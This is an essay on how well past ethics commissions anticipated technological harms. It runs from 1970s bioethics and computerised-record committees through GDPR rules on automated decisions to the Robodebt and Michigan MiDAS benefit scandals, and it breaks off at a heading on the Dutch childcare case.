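# How Well Ethics Commissions Anticipated the Problems of New Technologies

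## What ethics commissions do and how to judge their foresight

An ethics commission is a body that a government, parliament or public agency appoints to advise on the moral, legal and social questions a technology raises. Some are called committees, task forces or inquiries. Most sit for a few years, hear evidence, publish a report and dissolve, though some countries keep a standing commission. Since the 1970s such bodies have advised on medical research, computerised records, human embryos, genetic tests, automated driving and artificial intelligence, often while the technology was young. Their reports record what informed people expected to go wrong at the time, so after enough years readers can compare those expectations with what happened.

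Commission members warn that particular harms may occur and recommend safeguards. Some also propose a legal framework that specifies who should need a licence, what should be a crime and which regulator should decide the cases in between. They do not pass laws, and how far anyone must heed them depends on the terms of their appointment. The first American commission may have had the strongest terms so far. According to the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1995), written by an Institute of Medicine committee, the commission's founding statute required the health department to publish each recommendation and respond in writing within 180 days.

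### The commissions since 1974

That first body was the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which Congress created in 1974 to examine the ethics of medical and behavioural research. Its eleven members wrote ten reports by 1978. Four dealt with research on groups that cannot freely consent: fetuses, children, prisoners and people in institutions for the mentally infirm. The others covered subjects such as psychosurgery and the review boards that approve experiments. The best known of the ten, the Belmont Report, set out three principles for research on human beings: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

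*Bioethics Committees and Commissions*, an encyclopedia article, traces its successors up to 2004. An Ethics Advisory Board began work in 1978 and lost its funding and mandate in 1980. Federal rules still required the board's approval for research on in vitro fertilisation, so such research virtually stopped. A President's Commission produced ten reports between 1981 and 1983. Congress then set up a Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, which first met in September 1988, less than a week before its original expiry date. The abortion dispute ended it before it published anything. Presidential bodies followed in 1995 and 2001. France has had a permanent national committee since 1983, Britain's Warnock committee on assisted reproduction sat from 1982 to 1984, and UNESCO set up an international committee in 1993.

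Few of these bodies had forecasting as a main task. The National Commission was assigned a "special study" of the implications of advances in biomedical and behavioural science, and it went badly. According to the Federal Register's *Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (1979), a contractor ran a Delphi study between February and August 1976, sending 121 panellists successive rounds of questionnaires, each based on the answers to the last. The questionnaires covered five fields likely to cause ethical trouble over the next twenty years. The special study also included a public opinion survey and a four-day colloquium. The commissioners' conclusions were general, and their main recommendation was that the government appoint another commission to anticipate such problems. They also conceded that the biggest controversy since their appointment, over recombinant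 DNA (the splicing of genes from one organism into another), had been "almost totally unforeseen", even by the scientists involved.

Bradford Gray, who had been on the commission's staff, surveyed its former members and staff in 1993 and searched legal and medical databases for citations (Gray 1995, *Bioethics Commissions*). Eight of the twelve respondents listed the special study among the reports that were collecting dust, none credited it with any effect on policy, and the databases held no citation of it. Gray's explanation is that the topic had no champion: the staff director and several commissioners distrusted the Delphi method, the contractor had little contact with them, and the commissioners' own text filled ten pages in front of a thick appendix. The episode is therefore weaker evidence that forecasting is impossible than it first appears, because it may show only that people forecast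 poorly when they do not want to do it.

The Institute of Medicine committee was asked to assess the nation's capacity to "anticipate, recognize, and respond to" ethical problems. It decided that anticipation was impractical, since most past dilemmas would have been impossible to predict, and settled for "early recognition".

Many defenders of commissions judge them by results other than foresight. Gray's respondents described success in terms of the quality of a commission's report and its influence on later debate, on how researchers and doctors behave, and on law. Foresight was not a separate category, though some respondents praised a 1983 report on genetic screening for it. The clearest legal success was *Defining Death* (1981), which led most American states to adopt a common definition of death that covered patients whose brains had ceased to function. A decade later, some of the staff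 who worked on it still thought its reasoning incoherent. That hardly matters if a commission's job is to help a divided country agree on a law it can accept. But a law can work smoothly and still guard against the wrong things, and legislators who build on a commission's report inherit its oversights, so foresight should be judged separately.

### Six ways a forecast can turn out

Britain's Royal Commission on Motor Cars, appointed in September 1905, is a much older example that shows how the scoring works. It reported in July 1906 and had the same job as an ethics commission, though nobody called it one.

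A *hit* is a harm that a commission warned of and that later occurred. The recommendations listed in The Spectator (1906) included a special penalty for anyone drunk in charge of a car, which makes sense only as a warning that people would drive drunk. People did drive drunk, and continued to long after Parliament made it a crime.

An *unheeded warning* is a hit where the safeguard the commission recommended was not adopted, or was adopted but not applied. Britain's motor-car commissioners, for example, recommended a limit of twelve miles an hour in towns and villages, at dangerous corners and on steep hills. In October 1906 the minister John Burns told the House of Commons that he was considering the report but had no plans yet to legislate (Hansard, 1906). There was still no new law in July 1908, when a member of the House of Lords reported a count of 932 motor accidents and 215 deaths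 from the previous year's newspapers (Hansard, 1908). Those figures cover every kind of road, so we cannot tell from them how many people a village limit would have saved.

A *miss* is a harm that occurred but that the commission had not warned of. Lead poisoning from petrol is an example, though the commissioners of 1906 could hardly have foreseen it because oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s.

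A *false alarm* is a commission's warning of a harm that did not occur on the feared scale, when no safeguard explains why. The closest example is recombinant DNA. In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments because it feared they could create dangerous microbes. No epidemic followed. Federal safety rules for laboratories may have helped prevent one at first, but officials relaxed those rules within a few years and there was still no epidemic.

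An *averted harm* is one that a commission warned of and that did not occur, plausibly because someone adopted a safeguard. In 1906, the main complaint about cars was dust. The commissioners found that a car raised little dust below ten miles an hour and far more between twelve and twenty, and they wanted the taxes on motorists spent on better roads. Commercial Motor's *Royal conclusions* describes how David Lloyd George's 1909 budget adopted this principle, with a graduated licence duty and a tax of threepence a gallon on petrol. Sealed roads raise little dust, and the nuisance faded. But a count made in 1908 would have listed dust as an unheeded warning, so whether a harm counts as averted depends on when the count is made.

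Finally, a *scope exclusion* is a subject that the commission, or whoever appointed it, defined as outside its task. The Gazette (1905) printed the motor-car commission's instructions, which covered the existing Motor Car Acts, foreign law, possible amendments, damage to roads, and taxes. The instructions omitted the effect of cars on the shape of towns and the loss of horses, which a peer feared in 1908 would weaken the army.

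### Two measures and an invented example

Two fractions summarise a commission's record. One is the share of later harms that it warned of:

hits ÷ (hits + misses)

The other is the share of its warnings that came true:

hits ÷ all warnings

Suppose a commission issues ten warnings, six of which come true, and four other harms occur that it never mentioned. It warned of six of the ten harms that occurred, so it scores 6 of 10 on the first measure. Six of its ten warnings came true, so it also scores 6 of 10 on the second, though the two scores match only by coincidence. A commission that issued fifty warnings and caught all ten harms would score 10 of 10 on the first measure but 10 of 50 on the second. One figure alone is of little use, because a commission could get a perfect score on the first measure by warning of everything.

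If two of the four warnings that did not come true concerned harms that were averted, it seems unfair to count them as errors. Leaving them out gives 6 of 8, and counting them as successes gives 8 of 10. Similarly, if two of the four harms the commission did not mention were outside its remit, its members caught 6 of the 8 they were free to discuss, although the public was warned of only six of the ten harms it experienced. Neither measure accounts for severity, and missing one severe harm can matter more than predicting six minor ones.

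### Why the counting is hard

When a warning prevents a harm, it also removes the evidence that the warning was right. In the dust case, the harm and the safeguard are both on record, but the commission's share of the credit is still uncertain. In 1908, a year before the new taxes, Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, the motorists' main spokesman in the Lords, reported that villages in Hampshire and elsewhere already had dustless paving, paid for with public and private money. The roads might have improved without any commission. The doubt is greater for most averted harms, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the safeguard.

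Vague warnings have the opposite defect, since almost nothing can prove them wrong. For example, the National Commission's special study warns that new technologies "may have unanticipated and unwanted side effects", which will be true of any technology. Adding a probability does not help much when the event can happen only once. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) points out that nobody can refute a person who put the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s at 7 per cent, or at 98.6. Only a person who called the war certain would be plainly wrong. A warning should therefore count as a hit only if it names the harm and gives some idea of who would suffer it and how.

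That paper mainly concerns the third difficulty, hindsight bias, which is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of obscure events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible endings. One group read only the account. Four other groups were each also told a different ending, so three of the four endings were false. All the students then estimated the probability of each ending. Those who were told no ending put the probability of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. In all 24 such comparisons, students rated an ending as more likely when they had been told it happened, and its odds roughly doubled. When Fischhoff asked another class to answer as if they did not know the ending,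 they could not ignore it.

Later results are more mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful replication from 2021 with 890 participants and failures from 2024 and 2025. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022), which is not on that list, also found the effect. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memory of what they had expected drifted towards the outcome, but their ratings of how foreseeable it had been went down. The bias in memory probably matters less for commissions, because their expectations are in print. Another of Fischhoff's findings seems more worrying. Students who believed the British had won rated the fact that British officers learned caution after early defeats as more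 important (5.8 on a seven-point scale) than did students who believed the Gurkhas had won (4.1). Similarly, a reader who knows what went wrong will find the one sentence in a 200-page report that seems to predict it, and may overlook how little weight the report gave that sentence.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a careful commission, judged without bias, faces a structural problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. While a technology is young and easy to change, too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time they are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter, but nobody could have predicted its effect on the air. Decades later the effect was plain, but whole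 economies depended on cars as they were. Ethics commissions mostly advise at the early stage, when their advice is easy to follow but hard to get right.

Collingridge proposed favouring decisions that are easy to reverse instead of relying on prediction. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that reversibility costs money, and that without some forecast of the harms nobody can tell how much of it to pay for. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) also argues that designing for flexibility takes foresight. Croy thought the dilemma was too stark as well, because ignorance comes in degrees. The effects of the electric car, for example, were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car in 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that regulators have done better where the mechanism of harm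 was already well understood, even if the technology was new, and worse where the risk depended on how people and institutions would respond to it. If the same holds for foresight, commissions should be good at naming familiar harms in new settings and poor at predicting what companies, officials and users will do.

### Which commissions can be checked

A fair test needs a report that made specific claims before the technology, or the use in question, was widespread, and enough years since for harms to appear. Reports on four technologies meet those conditions reasonably well: computerised records (two committees, between 1973 and 1975), embryo research (the Warnock committee, 1984), genetic testing (an American task force, 1997) and automated driving (a German commission, 2017). The 2018 and 2019 commissions on algorithms are recent, but their foresight can also be checked because chatbots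 arrived so soon afterwards. All these bodies finished their work and became well known, which probably makes the record look better than it is. The committee that collapsed in the abortion dispute, for example, left nothing to assess.

Two of the technologies were already in use when the committees reported. By 1973 government departments and large companies kept records on computers, and in 1995, two years before the genetic testing task force reported, the Institute of Medicine committee described genetic screening moving from the research laboratory into ordinary medical care. Describing a harm that is already visible takes little foresight, so the harder test for those committees is what they said about uses that were still rare, such as decisions left wholly to a computer or DNA tests sold directly to the public.

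## 1973–1975: Two committees on computerised records

In the early 1970s, governments in several rich countries asked committees what would happen once computers kept most of the records about people. The committees reported in 1972 in Sweden and Canada, in 1973 in the United States and in 1975 in France. The American and French reports are a good test of foresight because both led to laws and they disagreed on a point that later events have settled.

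### The American committee

Elliot Richardson, the US Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), set up an advisory committee on "automated personal data systems", which first met in spring 1972. Its members included the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, two state legislators, a union official and people who ran large databases. Willis Ware, a researcher at the Rand Corporation, chaired it from early 1973. Most members saw little urgency at first but changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. HEW published their report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, in July 1973.

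The committee traced the dangers to three effects of computers on record keeping. Computers let organisations process far more data, make data much easier to access within and between organisations, and leave organisations dependent on technicians who rarely meet the people the records describe.

Extra capacity is a problem because it is expensive. A manager who has paid for it wants to spread the cost over as much data as possible and keep the handling simple, so people have to fit themselves into boxes on a form. A clerk can write an explanation in the margin of a paper file, but can add one to a computer file only if the designer left space for it. Changing the rules is also harder with a computer. When the government altered some family allowance rates, the computer centre that paid 700,000 families in the Paris area could not handle the change, and staff had to clear the backlog by hand.

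The committee worried that technicians would treat questions of social policy as questions of efficiency. Its main example was a health system on an Indian reservation in the Southwest, with records on 14,000 people. The system logged every contact with a clinic, picked out "high risk" groups and showed doctors which tests a patient had missed. The committee considered a patient who comes in with a scratched wrist, blames a rusty nail, and has a past emotional disorder on file. It asked whether he would still be as likely to go home with a bandage as to be committed as a suicide risk, and whether he should be. It did not answer, and it accepted that the patients were probably better off with the system.

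### The National Driver Register

The best example of easy access, which involved no misuse, was the US Department of Transportation's central register of drivers whose licences a state had refused or withdrawn. If Missouri revoked a man's licence and he applied in Illinois without mentioning it, Illinois officials could learn of the revocation within 24 hours. Before the register existed, they would have had to ask every other state, so they checked only applicants who looked suspicious. With the register, most states found it cheaper to put all their applications on magnetic tape and check them all, which the committee called a dragnet.

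The computer matched people imprecisely, producing about 5,000 possible matches a day, which staff cut by hand to about 500 probable ones. The register's operators estimated that three-quarters of the 500 were right. The other 125 people a day might have to prove that no state had withdrawn their licence. If the register ran every day, that would be more than 45,000 people a year.

Assuming the staff threw out no genuine matches, only 375 of the original 5,000 were right, or 7.5 per cent, compared with 75 per cent of those left after the check by hand. Searching every applicant turns up mostly innocent people, because few applicants are offenders and even a low error rate among the rest produces more false matches than true ones. A match was only supposed to prompt a state to look further, but at least one state put the whole burden of proof on the applicant.

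Reporting this took little foresight, since the register was already running. Reporting the errors in police computers took little foresight either, since people in California were already suing over them in 1973, mostly because a local force had failed to report that it had recovered a stolen car or cancelled a warrant. The committee added a general mechanism. When a search costs almost nothing, organisations search everyone, and the people wrongly matched suffer the consequences. This is a usable prediction about any large matching system, and it fits Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised false debts against welfare recipients more than four decades later.

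The sentence that reads most like a prediction of such schemes is in the foreword by Caspar Weinberger, who had succeeded Richardson as secretary. He warned that some uses of computers for record keeping would turn out to be "oversimplified solutions to complex problems", with some of the most disadvantaged citizens as their victims. He also praised computers for helping to remove ineligible people and overpayments from the welfare rolls. The committee came close to his warning in its own text, remarking that the people whom such systems label and number have very little say in whether the systems should exist.

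### Five principles

The committee's remedy was a federal Code of Fair Information Practice, which would bind every organisation, public or private, that kept personal records on a computer. It rested on five principles:

- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People must have a way to find out what a record says about them and how the organisation uses it.
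- People must have a way to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must have a way to correct or amend a record about themselves.
- Any organisation that creates, keeps, uses or passes on personal records must make sure that they are reliable enough for the intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

The HEW committee expected people to enforce the code partly by suing. It knew that few had sued over records so far, and suggested that perhaps nobody had suffered enough, that people often never learned a record had caused their trouble, and that the damages were usually too small to be worth a lawsuit. The draft code therefore allowed class actions, punitive damages and the recovery of lawyers' fees.

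Congress wrote much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974, but only for federal agencies. It also adopted only part of the committee's advice on Social Security numbers. The committee opposed any universal identifier and wanted people to have a legal right to withhold their number from anyone not entitled by federal statute to ask for it. The Act let people refuse government bodies, with exceptions, and in 1976 Congress allowed states to require the number for taxes, welfare and driving licences. Private companies could still ask for the number and use it to tell customers apart.

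### SAFARI and the French commission

The French commission was set up because of a scandal over a project known as SAFARI. Since 1970, INSEE, the national statistics institute, had been moving its register of everyone born in France onto magnetic tape. All government departments were to use the register's number for each person, which would have made it easy to link school, military, medical and tax files. In March 1974 *Le Monde* ran a headline linking the project's name to a hunt for the French (Vitalis, 1976, *Informatique & libertés*). The Prime Minister barred ministries from linking their files without his permission and asked for a commission. Its members, mostly senior judges, officials and professors, worked under a decree of November 1974. Their report is often called the Tricot report, after Bernard Tricot, the commission's general rapporteur.

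The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) looked for people whose freedoms computers had already harmed, and found few. Private agencies offered to tell employers which workers to distrust, for example, but they did not yet use computerised files. People could not see or contest their computer records, but the same was true of many paper files. The commissioners thought harm was rare partly because the machines were new and partly because tax officials, doctors and bankers still kept secrets as they always had. They did not expect it to stay rare, because the number of computers in public administration had more than doubled between 1970 and 1974, and the health insurance funds, which had ten million people on their computers, were planning for thirty million.

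Some of the future risks they listed are too vague to score, such as "heavier social control", which could describe almost any later development. Others name a harm and how it would come about. One is that computers have a reputation for never making mistakes, although they can detect contradictions in their data but cannot recognise a false premise or a biased inference, and that people who use the results have an interest in invoking the computer's authority. Another is that records would fix labels on people who could once have shaken them off, so that bad customers would get no second chance at a bank and misconduct at school would follow a pupil for life. The commissioners also feared that statistics would become so detailed that officials would judge a person by his group, relying on a precise and convincing picture that might be wrong in his case.

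The most original section of the report is about being able to dispute the "truths" that computers produce. Earlier privacy proposals mainly gave people rights over the data, but the commissioners thought that the reasoning applied to the data would matter more and more. Their main example was the mathematical model that officials consult before a complex decision, such as where to build or what to invest in. The official formally responsible usually cannot take such a model apart and has only common sense to set against an impressive mass of figures. Power therefore moves to the people who built the model, and the official may never find out if they designed it to favour one outcome.

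They proposed that officials should never rely on a model's conclusions alone, and that its builders should disclose their data, their sources and the reasoning behind the programs. Anyone who used such a technique for a decision affecting people's freedoms should have to declare it and answer questions from experts chosen by a new regulator. Organisations should also keep a record of the data and programs long enough for a later check.

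Vitalis, who taught computing in Nantes, welcomed this broader view but thought the commission had not gone far enough. He doubted that a right to inspect one's own file would protect people much, because it sets one person against a large organisation. He also complained that privacy laws everywhere exempted the files he considered most dangerous, those of the police, the army and the security services.

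### Could files be linked?

The two committees reached different conclusions about the linking of files, which had frightened the French public. The HEW committee judged the possibility that many data banks would be merged into a master file, and used to produce a dossier on nearly everybody, "currently remote". It reasoned that files had different structures and often lacked the information needed to match people with certainty, that organisations guarded their own data, and that probably no organisation outside government could afford the work. The committee still called public concern about linked files well founded, and pointed out that some existing systems had some of the effects of a national data bank.

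The same question was one of the main concerns of the Commission Informatique et libertés, which found that files could already be linked. Government files almost always contained a name, a first name and a postal address, and many were sorted by town. Software on the market could match very dissimilar files, and specialists called the results excellent. Matching without a common number was slower, more expensive and less reliable, but it worked. The commissioners therefore thought that banning a single identifier would give people little real protection. They preferred to require each organisation to state publicly which other systems its files would exchange data with, and to let the regulator object.

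The French judgement has held up better. In 1977 HEW itself began comparing computerised welfare rolls with the federal payroll. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of nine data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal information. One held 3,000 categories of data on nearly every US consumer, and another had information on 1.4 billion purchases. The brokers had built their files from public records, shops, websites and one another.

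The American committee did qualify its claim with "currently", and private dossiers on nearly everybody may well have been out of reach in 1973. But it was wrong to be reassured by obstacles that were mostly matters of cost. It did warn that when administrative data end up in a dossier, neither the person concerned nor the new holder can know what purpose the data may one day serve. That warning proved correct but went unheeded, because Congress never applied the proposed code to private companies in general.

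### Insiders and intruders

The HEW committee also thought the public worried about the wrong kind of leak. It argued that technical barriers could make almost any computer installation safer than a paper archive, unless the intruder had detailed knowledge of the system and perhaps secret access to the building. Most leaks came from employees who took bribes or did favours for friends, so the real problem was authorised people misusing their access.

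In 2017 outsiders stole the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 147 million Americans, nearly half the population, from Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus. They broke in remotely through a known flaw in the software behind a web page, two months after a fix became available, and stayed in the company's network from May until late July. People used that page to dispute errors in their credit reports, a right the committee had wanted everyone to have. In 2019 Equifax agreed to a settlement of at least 575 million dollars. American prosecutors later charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft.

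Verizon's annual reports, which pool thousands of breaches, have consistently attributed most of them to outsiders rather than insiders. Outsiders also stole customer records from the DNA-testing company 23andMe in 2023. Insiders still do harm, and the committee may have been right that they caused more leaks in 1973. But it was describing the present in a chapter about latent dangers, and Weinberger's foreword already assumed that high-speed networks would link the computers. The committee raised the possibility of intrusion but played it down, so its record here is closer to a miss than a hit.

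The French report was a little better on security. The committee also heard that human error caused most security failures, and it thought computerised statistics were less likely to leak than paper ones. But it warned that networks with distant terminals might increase the number and scale of incidents, and it judged existing precautions insufficient.

The American committee made both misjudgements because it assumed that computers would remain expensive machines run by specialists. It thought it safe to predict that this would not change radically in the next few years, with "no dramatic breakthroughs" in sight, but personal computers were on sale by 1975. That year, the French commissioners expected growing numbers of doctors, nurses, lawyers and administrators to learn to do some of the specialists' work themselves.

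### From Article 2 to Article 22

France turned the commission's main ideas into law in January 1978. The final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), created a regulator, the CNIL. Under Article 2, no court could base a judgement of someone's behaviour on a computer-generated profile of that person, and no public body or company could make such a profile the *sole* basis of a decision. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the data and reasoning in any automated process whose results were used against them. Under Article 36, when a person disputed a record, the organisation usually had to prove that it was correct. In the strictest American state, applicants flagged by the driver register had to prove that the record was wrong.

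Article 3 came directly from the section on disputing computers' "truths", and for a long time almost nothing came of it. Noé Wagener, a law professor, tells its history in a conference report edited by Réveillère (2023), *Journée sur les algorithmes d'aide à la décision publique*. In 1983 the CNIL predicted that the article might become fundamental. Three years later it required two local authorities to publish the points scales that their computers used for welfare and social housing. The commission never developed a general doctrine, and it stopped citing the article around 2000, just as the use of algorithms in decisions was growing fast. In 2004 Parliament limited the right to cases involving personal data and decisions with legal effects, and added an exception for copyright. When a French law of 2016 introduced rules on public algorithms, many people thought they were new.

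Article 2 had more influence abroad. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive took up the idea, giving people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated them, for instance their creditworthiness or conduct. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not it involves a profile. It adds an exception for explicit consent. When a decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision. The GDPR rule covers more decisions than the French one did, but it also allows more exceptions.

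The weak point in every version is the word "solely". An organisation can have an employee approve whatever the computer proposes and say that a human decided. Courts have become less willing to accept this. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had shut drivers out of its app by automated decision, because its staff had played little more than a symbolic part. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. In February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month, it held that companies must explain the procedure they actually applied in terms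 a person can understand, and that a complex formula is not enough.

These rulings bring EU law closer to what the Tricot commission wanted, but they might not have helped the 125 American drivers. Staff had checked each of those matches by hand and got a quarter of them wrong, so a rule against purely automated decisions might not have applied.

EU lawmakers are now amending the article. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs. The proposal would recast Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also specify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it, which would make the contract exception much easier to use. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving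 the EU, has gone further. An Act of June 2025 permits most solely automated decisions as long as the organisation offers safeguards such as human review, and keeps strict limits only on those that use sensitive data such as health records.

The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. They must now negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. Until the three agree, the existing wording of Article 22 and the Court's strict reading of it remain in force.

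## Automated benefit systems and the warnings of the 1970s

Welfare agencies rely on what claimants tell them about their income and families, and some claimants make mistakes or lie. For decades officials could investigate only the cases that looked worst. In the 2010s several governments began using computers to look for error and fraud among all claimants at once, the dragnet that the HEW committee had described in 1973. The best documented example is Australia's Robodebt scheme.

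### Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit falls as earnings rise. The Department of Human Services (DHS) had long compared those reports with the annual pay that employers declared to the tax office. Officers used to investigate about 20,000 files with large discrepancies each year. They read each file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact pay details.

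In February 2015 DHS proposed to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three past tax years, about fourteen times the old rate. The government included the plan in that year's budget, as part of a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, later led the Royal Commission into the scheme, and her overview, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how it worked.

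DHS wrote to claimants telling them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, could not explain it or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the program spread the pay evenly over the period the employer had named, which was often the whole tax year. Where the average was high enough to reduce the benefit, DHS treated the reduction as an overpayment. It could add a 10 per cent penalty, deduct the money from current benefits or tax refunds, and use debt collectors.

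Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

Suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (these are invented round numbers). An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce her benefit by A$450. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid by 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, and the penalty raises the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

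Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earned the same amount in every fortnight of the period, and people with such steady earnings seldom need benefits for half the year. If the employer had given the exact dates she worked, the program would have assigned all the pay to the 13 working fortnights and found no debt, but employers were only required to give the tax year. Even if she had gone online and truthfully confirmed that she earned A$26,000, her answer would have triggered the averaging, and nobody warned claimants of this.

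The 1973 report had described how managers under pressure to save money make people collect data about themselves. DHS left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to use the website. It asked for proof of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its site had told claimants to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had since closed. As in the strictest state that used the American driver register, people had to disprove a match that the authorities had not checked. Those who wanted to contest a debt could not see how DHS had calculated it, because the notices did not explain. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials could expect automatic debts for most of the rest. By late January 2017 DHS had applied averaging to 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

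### Advice that officials set aside

Australian law already contained the most important safeguard. The Social Security Act 1991 ties the benefit to what a person earns in each fortnight, so that help arrives when it is needed. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for the policy, advised that income averaging might not be consistent with the Act. The proposal that went to ministers in February 2015 acknowledged that the law would have to change. Officials then prepared a version for Cabinet in which they did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was needed.

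In September 2016 DHS expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By Christmas the press was reporting many plainly wrong debts, and one story concerned a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, opened an inquiry. DSS gave him a new opinion by one of its own lawyers, which cited no statute or case and approved averaging as a last resort. When he pressed for the earlier advice, officials told him, falsely, that DHS had since adjusted the design. In April 2017 he reported that the system followed the law, and ministers used his report to answer critics.

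Members of the appeals tribunal nevertheless set aside some debts, ruling that an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The law required DSS to take account of relevant tribunal decisions. DHS could have asked for an appeal, which might have settled the question, but it recalculated the individual debts and otherwise ignored the rulings. They were easier to ignore because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice also concluded that averaging was impermissible, and nobody asked the firm to finish it.

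Two women then took their cases to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, told the government that averaged pay could not prove a debt without further evidence, and in November it stopped relying on averages alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of roughly A$1,960 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

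A class action settlement paid out another A$112 million in 2022. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence not considered in the first settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, so payments will average about A$3,800. Fixed payments were due to begin in October 2026, but people who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028. The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, The New Daily (2026) reports, compared with the A$1.7 billion it had hoped the whole package would save.

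The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report cleared four other people, including Scott Morrison, who approved the proposal's development as minister and later became prime minister. The Commission did not refer the two officials for prosecution because their key admissions are inadmissible in criminal court.

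Holmes asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decision-making. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) also recommends plain explanations of how each system works, a clear route to review, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a body with power to audit the systems. The French commission had proposed most of this in 1975.

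### Michigan's MiDAS

DHS called its demands debts, but Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused people of fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015 it used MiDAS, a US$52 million computer system, to accuse about 40,000 people. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state later admitted nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives an error rate as high as 93 per cent. The agency imposed large fines automatically and seized wages and other assets. Some of the accused lost their homes or went bankrupt.

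A federal appeals court described the claimants' allegations in 2019. They said the agency spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual pay, and suspected anyone who had reported no income for some of those weeks. It then allegedly sent a questionnaire with ready-made answers, often to an online account that the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as proof of fraud. This resembles the 1973 complaint about forms that make people fit themselves into boxes, but here choosing the wrong box could lead to a finding of fraud.

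Michigan ignored a constitutional safeguard, the rule that a state may not take someone's property without notice and a chance to be heard. Enforcing that rule took years because the state argued that its victims could not claim damages. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2022. The state then agreed to pay US$20 million, on top of earlier refunds of US$20.8 million, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000, while the lawyers' list of eligible people had about 8,100 names. Most of the 40,000 get nothing from the settlement because it covers only people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015.

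Of these schemes, MiDAS is the clearest example of an ignored warning. Congress did not apply the HEW committee's proposed record-keeping code to state agencies. In 1988 it barred federal agencies from cutting a benefit based on a computer match until someone had independently verified the match and the person had a chance to reply. A similar rule in Michigan would have stopped most of the false accusations.

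### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

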